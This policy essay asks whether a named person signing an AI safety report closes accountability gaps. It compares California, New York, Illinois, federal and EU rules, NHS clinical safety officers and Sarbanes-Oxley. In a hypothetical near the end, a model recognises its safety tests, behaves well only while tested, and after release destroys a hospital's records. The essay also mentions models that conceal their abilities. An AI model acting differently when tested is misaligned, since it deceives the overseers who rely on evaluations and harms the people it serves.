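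Section 302 has no counterpart to this last requirement. Its certification has fixed wording, so investors don't learn from it how a chief financial officer checked the accounts. If the head of safety had read 50 of the 20,000 transcripts and her boss had then signed under SB 1047, he would have had to tell the Attorney General what he and his staff had reviewed. An official could have seen immediately how little 50 transcripts could prove, and could have called the supplier of the grading model to ask how many dangerous transcripts the model misses.

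The first statement was due within 30 days after the model's release, so an officer's refusal to sign would not have kept the model off the market the way a Qualified Person's refusal holds back a batch.

The penalties also fell on the company. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. A false statement that had not yet endangered anyone would not have triggered these penalties. The Attorney General could have sued for an injunction and legal costs, but the bill set no penalty for the officer who signed. From 2026, the lead auditor would have had to sign a separate annual report, and auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules would have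 faced smaller fines.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them, and did not list the officer's signature among his reasons.

### California and New York: reports without a signer

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. According to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), this made California the first state with safety and disclosure rules written for frontier AI. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* traces the law back to SB 1047. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish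 a report when they release a new model.

SB 53 does not include the earlier requirement for an officer's signature. It forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so honesty alone is not enough. This is close to a negligence standard, and it is stricter than the perjury clause that SB 1047's opponents feared. But it applies to the company, which faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue, and the share falls as revenue grows.

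Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with California's law. The duties it lists include frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but no personal signature in either state. The RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident under the New York law and 15 days under California's. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

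If the vice-president in the battery example worked for an AI developer in California, the state could fine her employer for the false report she approved. To find out who was responsible, investigators would have to reconstruct who had seen what, as they did after Grenfell. SB 53 gives investigators another way to find out by protecting certain employees who report dangers, but it does not require any of them to state in advance that the safety report is complete.

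### Illinois: the outside auditor signs

Illinois was the first state to require a signature. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The act's main addition to the California and New York model is independent verification, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls it.

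From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with revenues above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to report favorably.

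The auditor certifies compliance, which is easier to establish than safety. Under the Act, the developer's own framework defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities become a catastrophic risk. If a company sets those thresholds too high but follows its framework, the lead auditor can honestly certify that it complied. The Qualified Persons who released contaminated valsartan were in a similar position, except that regulators had approved their specifications.

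The auditor's access may also be a problem. She is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may require her to read them on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or copies. These precautions make sense for secrets that a hostile government would like to steal, but they make it harder for her to compare documents seen months apart and notice that a test result is missing from the later one.

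Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act, through civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the Act. Latham & Watkins expect qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical expertise and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

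The audit must also cover how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for carrying out its framework. An outside auditor will therefore judge whether these staff have enough authority, but the Act does not require them to sign anything.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The federal bill of July 2026 went further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It defined a "large" frontier developer as one that had revenues above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one had revenues above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion.

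The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), which the Department of Commerce would license to judge whether the company's precautions are *adequate*, as well as whether it has followed them.

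The IVO would report at least every six months. Its lead partner on the assessment would sign to certify that the report is accurate and omits no material information, that the IVO was qualified and free from conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommended corrections. Within another seven days, the same partner would sign an opinion on whether that response was adequate.

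The partner's certificate does not include the phrase "based on my knowledge". Read literally, it makes her guarantee that the report leaves out nothing material, although she depends on the developer to show her everything. Other parts of the bill soften this by prohibiting an IVO only from *knowingly* making a material misrepresentation or omission, and by requiring the report to describe any limits on the IVO's access. The bill contains no fine for the partner or the IVO, even for a knowing breach, although a general federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to the government.

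An IVO would also be immune from most lawsuits. Suppose a partner certifies a careless assessment, and the model then helps someone release a poison that kills 100 people. The families could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might be willing to assess a risk that could bankrupt them, but this immunity also covers gross carelessness.

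The main threat to the IVO would be losing its licence, which the Department of Commerce would have to revoke if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make. This provision is clever because it rewards an assessor for recording an unwelcome finding. It would work only if the government could manage without the IVO whose licence it revoked, which would be hard if there were only two or three IVOs.

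No company officer signs under the bill. Its fault standards for the developer's own statements vary with the document:

- In the public report on a new model, the developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression. There is an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception adds little, since a company that knows a statement is inaccurate will seldom be making it in good faith.
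- In the report it sends to the government after an IVO assessment, the developer is liable for any material misrepresentation or omission. The clause does not require knowledge.

In both cases the company would pay up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The bill requires large developers to identify their main owners and three points of contact to the government, but none of them has to vouch for a safety report.

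The bill provides for prison, for up to 10 years, only when someone wilfully breaches an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, or directs somebody else to. If an executive knowingly approved a misleading public safety report, the company would be fined, but the executive would not face prison. This difference is defensible because an order is specific and leaves little room for honest mistakes, but the government would probably rely on the safety reports to decide whether to issue one.

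### From July to December 2026 in Congress

The July bill moved slowly. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing in late August for a committee to consider it in September and to add language on containing AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

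Senators from both parties were negotiating a separate safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations, so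 much of the assurance would still come from outsiders. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would test models itself and rely less on certificates. The July bill would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including Illinois's audit requirement, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

Any of these bills that has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The White House is moving faster on auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

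### A signature for the company in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a signature from a named person, but mainly for products other than frontier models. Once its rules for *high-risk* systems apply, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must draw up a declaration of conformity. Under Annex V, the declaration must identify the system, state that it complies with the Act, and cite any technical standards the company used. It must also be signed, and give the signer's name and job and the organisation they signed for.

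Annex V also requires a statement that the company issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". The signature shows that the document is genuine and that the company stands behind it. The Act does not prescribe the signer's seniority or qualifications, so a junior compliance manager could sign if the company authorised it. If the declaration is false, the company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for failing in its duties. The maximum fine for supplying misleading information to the authorities is lower. The authorities consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent when they set the amount, but they need not prove either to establish that the company broke the rules.

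General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fall under separate rules that do not require a declaration of conformity. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of these models comply. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to define who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The executive in charge of support and monitoring may not also run activities that create the risks, such as research or product development.

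This arrangement resembles the statements of responsibilities used in British banking regulation, and it avoids the conflict that members of Boeing's unit faced when they approved parts they had designed. But a British regulator can fine a bank manager who fails in the area assigned to her. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer, while the executive named in the developer's plan is accountable only to her employer.

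### Clinical safety officers

English health care has a stronger requirement for a named signer. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it, require each to appoint a *clinical safety officer*. The officer must be an experienced clinician with a current professional registration and training in risk management. The officer approves the clinical safety case, a report presenting the argument that the software is acceptably safe for its intended use.

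Suppose a company sells an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. NHS England's 2025 guidance on such tools requires compliance with both standards. The manufacturer's officer records how a draft could harm a patient, such as by leaving out a penicillin allergy. For each hazard, she and her colleagues estimate how severe and likely the harm is and decide what would reduce it. They might require the doctor to read and approve each draft before it enters the patient's record. If she is satisfied with the remaining risk, she approves the safety case.

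The hospital's officer then has to ask whether that protection will work locally. Evidence on automation bias makes it quite likely that a doctor with ten minutes per patient will approve drafts without reading them. The officer could ask for a trial comparing a sample of drafts with recordings. Two clinicians therefore examine the same tool from different positions, and the hospital's officer can observe how people use it.

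A clinical safety officer is much like a Qualified Person. She needs expertise to do the job, and her professional registration is her own, not the company's. If she approves a safety case dishonestly or with serious negligence, her professional regulator, such as the General Medical Council for doctors, can suspend her or end her career. The regulator would have to find her fitness to practise impaired, so an honest misjudgement would not normally be enough. She is also usually an employee or a paid contractor, so she depends on the company as a Qualified Person does.

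The role suits health software because a clinician can recognise most of the harms, such as the effect of a missed penicillin allergy on a patient. No profession has comparable experience of frontier models that conceal their abilities, and no regulator could yet strike off an AI safety researcher for signing a careless report.

### Proposals for a named company officer

Two proposals from 2026 would give a named officer of the AI company a formal role. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February preprint, models its proposal on the certification of company accounts. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also called for a named officer. In July, the group had criticised the federal bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

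Supporters of an executive signature can point out that, under laws that rely on auditors, the lead auditor signs, but the company's executives decide when to release a model, how much time to allow for testing and which records the auditor sees. If the research team doesn't share a worrying result, the auditor's certificate will be wrong through no fault of hers, whereas an executive can order the team to hand over the result.

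Having to sign would also give the executive a reason to collect sub-certifications, or signed statements, from the people who ran the tests. A researcher who had mentioned a problem in a meeting and heard nothing more would have to put it in writing or sign a false statement. This could happen before release, while the company could still repeat the test or delay the model.

One of the main arguments from opponents of SB 1047 was that fear of prosecution would drive people away from the work. The record of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that they exaggerated the danger, since prosecutors rarely succeed against an executive who denies knowing that a report was false. But even a small risk of prison can change how people write. An officer who is liable for each sentence has a reason to remove specific claims and leave sentences like "we conducted extensive testing", which are hard to prove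 false and give the public no useful information. Civil penalties for unreasonable statements would create less of this pressure than criminal ones, but would not remove it.

A harder objection is that nobody has settled what the officer should certify. Accountants have a rulebook, and a Qualified Person has a licence that lists the acceptable limits for each test. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, defined acceptable protection against catastrophic risk as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". No test result can establish that, so two careful executives could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and a court could not easily find that either had attested falsely.

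This objection applies to a certificate that a model is safe, but much less to narrower statements, such as that the company ran the tests its framework requires on the version it released, that the report includes every failure, and that the officer has personally reviewed a described set of records. An investigator could check each statement against the company's files. The final text of SB 1047 moved partway towards this approach by requiring the officer to describe the verification process.

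Financial auditing already combines an outsider's signature with an insider's. Before US auditors give their opinion on a company's accounts, they must obtain a letter in which its managers confirm, among other things, that they have made all the financial records available. If the managers refuse, the auditor cannot give the company a clean opinion. An AI law could require a similar letter from the executive who approves a model's release, covering test results, known incidents and access to the model. The lead auditor in Illinois could ask for one in 2028 without a new law.

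## Whether a human signature closes the gap: the argument step by step

A letter from the executive who approves a model's release would put a company officer's name beside the auditor's. The case for expecting that name to prevent false safety reports rests on five premises:

1. If nobody signs a safety report, nobody answers for it when it turns out to be false.
2. The signer can stop the release.
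3. The signer can detect a material fault in the report.
4. Personal risk makes the signer look for faults.
5. The signer suffers consequences when she deserves them, and only then.

If all five premises are true, a signature closes the accountability gap. If people already answer for false reports without one, the signature is unnecessary. If any of the other four premises is false, the signature only moves the gap elsewhere.

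### The need for a signer

Many people have been held responsible for failures without signing anything. The DeCosters, for example, received prison sentences over contaminated eggs because of the positions they held in their company.

Punishing people for the positions they hold works best in a company like Quality Egg, where one man chose which barns to test. At a large AI developer, the heads of research, safety and product could each argue that the false report was somebody else's responsibility. A signature settles in advance who is responsible. A written statement of responsibilities, like those British banks use, does the same without requiring anyone to sign each report.

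A signature adds a deadline, because a named person must find a basis for the report or decline to sign before it goes out. The first premise is therefore too strong as it stands. People may well answer for an unsigned report, but only after investigators identify them, and none of them had to check that report beforehand.

### The power to stop a release

If a Qualified Person refuses to certify a batch of tablets, it stays in the warehouse. A frontier model is harder to hold back, because the company's own staff may use it for months before its public release. A refusal to sign at release comes too late if the model has already damaged the company's systems or helped an employee do something dangerous. After release, a company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers, but it cannot withdraw published weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

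Refusing to sign can also do more commercial damage at an AI developer than at a drug company. One rejected batch is a small part of a drug company's output, whereas a head of safety who refuses may block the AI developer's main product while a competitor launches. Members of Boeing's unit reported undue pressure over much smaller decisions.

Legislators can do more to fix this weakness than any other in the argument. They could require a signature before the company first uses a model widely in-house and again before it publishes the weights. They could also make the company disclose every refusal to the regulator and to anyone else it asks to sign, which the EU's batch release rules do not require. These measures would not remove the commercial pressure, but they would stop the company from responding to a refusal by quietly finding someone more willing to sign.

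### Finding the fault

A signer who has power must also be able to tell when to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a human overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Without these, oversight creates an illusion of human control. The head of safety who reads 50 of 20,000 transcripts has the control but very little of the understanding.

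A signer may miss errors even with good evidence close at hand. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computerised aid. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. They also missed an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. The aid did improve performance over all 100 events, with students who had it responding correctly to about 89 and the others to about 84. But it made students worse at noticing its mistakes, which a signer is there to catch.

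Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the broadest case against relying on people to catch a machine's errors. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasize human discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human oversight. He found little evidence that people can perform the role that any of these policies give them. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as they should have. American judges often override risk scores, but typically in ways that make the results worse, such as detaining people the algorithm recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green adds that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their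 staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

One reply is that signing differs from human oversight as Green defines it, which is judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. A police officer may have seconds to judge a match, but a signer can take weeks, look for patterns across thousands of results and order new tests. Gaube and colleagues treat this slower work as a separate layer of oversight. More time helps only if the signer can use it well, though, and reading more transcripts does not show how a model behaves when it detects no signs of a test.

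Another reply is that many of the experiments used the wrong people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found automation bias recruited paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The four studies that found no such bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. This is encouraging, but four studies are not many, and the radiologists who misread mammograms when they followed a machine's advice were experts doing a familiar task.

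Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A company could therefore improve its signer's chances of correcting errors for little money, for instance by linking each figure in the report to the raw results behind it.

The best answer to Green is to change what the signer has to detect. The third premise holds for narrow statements, such as "the report includes every test the system ran", but the narrower the statement, the less assurance it gives the public.

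### Whether personal risk makes people look

Psychologists cannot threaten volunteers with prison, so they have mostly studied a milder kind of accountability, in which people expect to have to justify themselves. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 such experiments and reports many desirable effects on decisions. It also warns that the findings do not always apply to public administration.

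Whether accountability helps depends on the conditions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask about their reasoning.

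In an interview with Beck (2017) for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Philip Tetlock said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." People tend to shift their judgments towards what they know their audience wants. Once they have committed themselves, they spend their effort defending what they said, which psychologists call *post-decisional bolstering*.

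A head of safety who first sees the full report a week before launch is in a poor position by these standards. She knows what her chief executive hopes to hear. If she told the board in the spring that testing was going well, she also has a past statement to defend. A law requiring the company to name her before testing began, and requiring her to answer to an outside inspector, would come closer to the conditions Lerner and Tetlock describe.

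Studies of accountability among people at work give mixed results. In an experiment with professional regulators, summarised by the research group Accountable Governance, accountability improved their recall of information and prevented them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, in which accountable managers sometimes emphasised what the people they answered to would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

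The aviation evidence is also less favourable to accountability than the student experiment on automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That comparison cannot show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful people may both feel more accountable and check more. But it fits the idea that imposing accountability from outside adds little for professionals who already take the job seriously.

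It is also unclear whether signers should answer for their methods or their results. Lerner and Tetlock's review favoured accountability to audiences interested in how people reach a judgement. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two approaches in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for reasoning. Forecasters who had to defend their reasoning shared more useful information with others.

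The forecasters regularly found out whether they had been right. Someone who signs reports about rare catastrophes may never find out, so she would probably learn less from being held accountable for accuracy. An inspector could give her some feedback by checking a few of her statements against the company's records each year.

### The retracted study on signing first

For several years, a well-known 2012 study by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman suggested that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment in which 13,488 car insurance customers reported their mileage. They proposed that signing first made people think about ethics while they could still decide to be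 honest. Governments tried the idea on their own forms.

Later experiments did not replicate the finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), written by a group that included all five original authors, reports six studies with 5,794 participants. Signing first made no difference in any of them, including a repeat of the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. The group also re-examined the insurance data and noticed that the two sets of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

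In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month, as Retraction Watch reported in *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*.

The failed replication concerns where a signature goes, and Kristal and colleagues made no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. Other laboratory studies have found that a pledge before a task can reduce cheating. The participants were reporting their own results and risked no punishment for lying, whereas a head of safety vouches for other people's work and might lose her career. The failed replication does remove one popular reason to expect a signature to work on its own, which is that it reminds people to be good. If signing duties make people look harder, it is more likely because they could be penalized and expect to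 be questioned.

### Defensive refusal and unfilled jobs

Personal risk can also make a signer too cautious. Suppose *p* is the chance that a report contains a material fault, and *q* is the chance that somebody penalises her if it does. *L* is what the penalty would cost her, and *b* is what she would lose in pay, promotion and goodwill by refusing to sign. If she thinks only of herself, she signs when

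*p* × *q* × *L* < *b*.

Suppose refusing to sign would cost her $50,000 and the penalty for signing a false report is $1 million. If only 4 per cent of false reports lead to a penalty, signing one she knows to be false has an expected cost of $40,000, which is less than the cost of refusing. If every false report leads to a penalty, she does better to refuse whenever *p*, the probability that the report is false, is above 5 per cent, so she would refuse to sign a report that was 94 per cent likely to be sound.

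That refusal would be excessive for a minor update to a translation tool, but if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, most people would want a better chance than 94 per cent. Still, a regulator should not judge signers only by the faults they catch, since a signer who rejects everything catches them all. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of how well people work with AI have to measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors.

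The signer can also check the report, which lowers *p*. Under a negligence standard, checking lowers *q* as well, because a careful signer has a defence if the report is false. Under strict liability, checking doesn't change *q*, so a nervous signer has less to gain from it and more reason to refuse to sign. This is a good argument for a reasonable-steps test like the British one.

The risk may also put off good candidates. People with savings and a reputation have the most to lose, and a company that cannot recruit them might appoint someone less able or less worried. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. British banks have filled senior posts for ten years under a negligence standard, but regulators have so rarely penalised anyone that this is weak evidence of how a strictly enforced duty would work. Few people know enough to judge a frontier model's safety tests, so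 losing candidates would hurt AI developers more than it hurts banks.

The SEC rarely pursues careless certification, so defensive refusal looks like the smaller problem. It would become serious if legislators combined frequent penalties with strict liability and did not protect signers who refuse.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the reverse, in which an automated system fails, an operator who had little control over it takes the blame, and the technology's reputation survives.

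One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and the gauge the operators relied on was misleading. A filter had been clogging for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

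Certification can help create a crumple zone. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, who then stalled the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that this left the pilot as the only part of the system that could officially malfunction.

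In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her properly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

People may be inclined to blame the human in such cases. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 participants considered a harmful mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank. The scenario did not show which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI system than to a human who worked with another person. They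 did so even when they imagined being the human. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has less autonomy. A jury that hears weeks of evidence might judge differently. Other experiments, however, have found that an AI adviser reduces the blame on a biased decision-maker about as much as a human adviser does.

Green worries that agencies exploit this tendency. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that sold the system were more responsible, because they had put it into use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) predicts the same in medicine, with a nurse blamed for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous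 advice.

Elish does not claim that the operators were innocent, or use the idea of a crumple zone to excuse everyone who works with a machine. The Uber driver's job was to monitor the car's systems and take over in an emergency. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the fault. Investigators spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known, and blame went to the manufacturer.

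A signer differs from all these operators because she can refuse before anything happens. Whether that protects her from becoming a crumple zone depends on her rank. A chief executive who decides the launch date and the testing budget is one of the people Elish thinks operators shield. A head of safety who has no veto and receives the results on Thursday for a Monday launch is in much the same position as the nurse.

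Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, show that their staff can oversee it effectively, and obtain public approval. The head of an agency could sign that justification. His critique applies strongly to signatures from frontline staff but only weakly to those from the people who choose the system. He would add that even excellent oversight can make an unjust system look respectable, and a careful attestation could make a reckless release look respectable too.

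### Three ways a gap can move

Sub-certifications can move the gap down to the people who sign them, who often know more than the executive but have less power to act. Suppose a test engineer certifies that her 500 tests ran correctly and mentions in a footnote that the model seemed to recognise many of them. The executive could order better tests but never reads the footnote. The engineer has disclosed the problem, and the executive can truthfully say that nobody told him it was serious.

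The chain can work without one person having all the knowledge and all the power if the engineer must report anything that limits her results and the executive must read each exception and answer it in writing.

A gap can also move to an outside auditor. She is less dependent on the company than its staff are, but under the Illinois law she cannot stop a release, and she sees what the company shows her. Her certificate may also make executives less careful. At Grenfell, Rydon went without a fire consultant partly because Exova had already produced a fire strategy. An AI company's executives could likewise rely on a clean audit, while the auditor assumes they have told her everything important. A signed letter from the executive would at least put that assumption in writing.

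The gap is hardest to see when a model does the grading. If a model marks 20,000 transcripts and nobody measures how many dangerous ones it misses, the report's most important judgement is made by something that no court can question or punish. The signer can say she relied on the grader, and the grader's developer can point to terms of use that disclaim responsibility for what customers do with it. Adding a second model may only repeat the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models that audit software rely too heavily on the assurances of another scanning tool, as people do. A simple remedy is to require a named person to sign for the grader's measured miss rate and for how the company measured it.

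### A deceived signer and a lucky one

Suppose a head of safety has the power to block the release and does everything anyone could ask. She measures the grader's miss rate, reads every transcript it flags and has outside evaluators repeat the most important tests. Then she signs a statement that the model does not destroy data without permission. But the model recognised the tests and behaved well in all of them. Three months after release, it wipes a hospital's records while trying to finish a routine task.

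The signer had the power to stop the release and looked as hard as she could, but no check available to her would have revealed the flaw. Strict liability would punish her though she did nothing wrong, while a negligence standard would excuse her and leave no one to blame for the false statement. The gap therefore remains whichever standard of fault the law applies to the signer.

The executives still have to explain why they chose to release a model whose behaviour outside tests nobody could check. They had an earlier chance to take precautions, which on Baum and colleagues' account is enough to make them answerable. The law could also make the company compensate the hospital without proof that anyone was at fault. Neither holding the executives answerable nor compensating the hospital would have saved the records. The head of safety's one mistake was to sign a sentence about the model's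 behaviour in general when her evidence covered only its behaviour in tests.

At another company, a head of safety signs the same sentence without opening the report. The report happens to be accurate, and the model never harms anyone. She had the power to stop the release and could have checked the evidence, but the personal risk did not lead her to check it. She deserves a penalty, but a law that punishes only false statements will not penalize her, because her statement was true.

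She will probably do it again. If one report in 100 contains a material fault, the chance that 50 reports in a row are sound is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so she could sign 50 reports unread and more likely than not get away with it. A statement about her own conduct would catch her. If she had to sign that she had read certain transcripts, that would be a lie however accurate the report was, and the computer's access log would show it. EU law already covers the equivalent case for medicines. A Qualified Person has a duty to make sure that the checks took place, so an authority can discipline her for certifying an unchecked batch even if every tablet is perfect.

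### Four signatures compared

| | Chief executive or chief financial officer, Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Qualified Person, EU medicines | Unit member, US aviation | Lead auditor of an AI developer, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Can correct the report or hold it back | Can keep a batch off the market | Can refuse a finding, but the FAA can reverse her decision | Cannot stop a release |
| Access | Can demand any record, but sees few transactions first-hand | Batch records, test results and audit reports | Company documents and tests, if colleagues tell her about design changes | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, sometimes without copies |
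| Independence | None, since she runs the company | Employee or contractor with her own qualification | Employee who acts for the FAA, with a legal ban on interference | Outsider whom the developer chooses and pays |
| Fault standard | Knowledge for the crime, and arguably negligence for the SEC's rule | Varies by country | The FAA can withdraw the delegation without proving fault | Unclear for the individual, as penalties fall mainly on the developer |
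| Sanctions imposed | Fewer than five SEC cases a year from 2020 to 2024 | No EU-wide count | No unit member tried over the 737 MAX | None yet, as audits begin in 2028 |

The Qualified Person comes closest to meeting the five premises, even though she depends on the company for her income. If an AI developer's head of safety had a legal veto and an outside auditor then checked that person's statement, the arrangement would combine some of the Qualified Person's strengths with some of the auditor's.

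No row of the table supports the claim that penalties reliably reach the people who deserve them, because the sanctions are rare, uncounted or still in the future. Frequent small penalties for careless statements would probably strengthen the argument more than a longer maximum prison sentence that no court imposes.

### A statement that a person could truthfully sign

The head of safety from the example of the 20,000 transcripts signs this specimen before the release. Her company has given her the power to block the release.

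> I make this statement about the model version identified in Annex A.
>
> 1. I have had written authority to block this release since testing began.
> 2. I compared the hashes of the version we tested and the version we plan to release, and they match.
> 3. The test system's log shows that it started 20,000 tests. The report accounts for all of them, including any that crashed or were stopped.
> 4. A grading model read every transcript. My staff tried it on 50 other transcripts we knew to be dangerous, and it flagged 40.
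> 5. I read all 416 transcripts that the grading model flagged in the main tests. I judged 16 of them dangerous. Annex B describes each one and what the company did about it.
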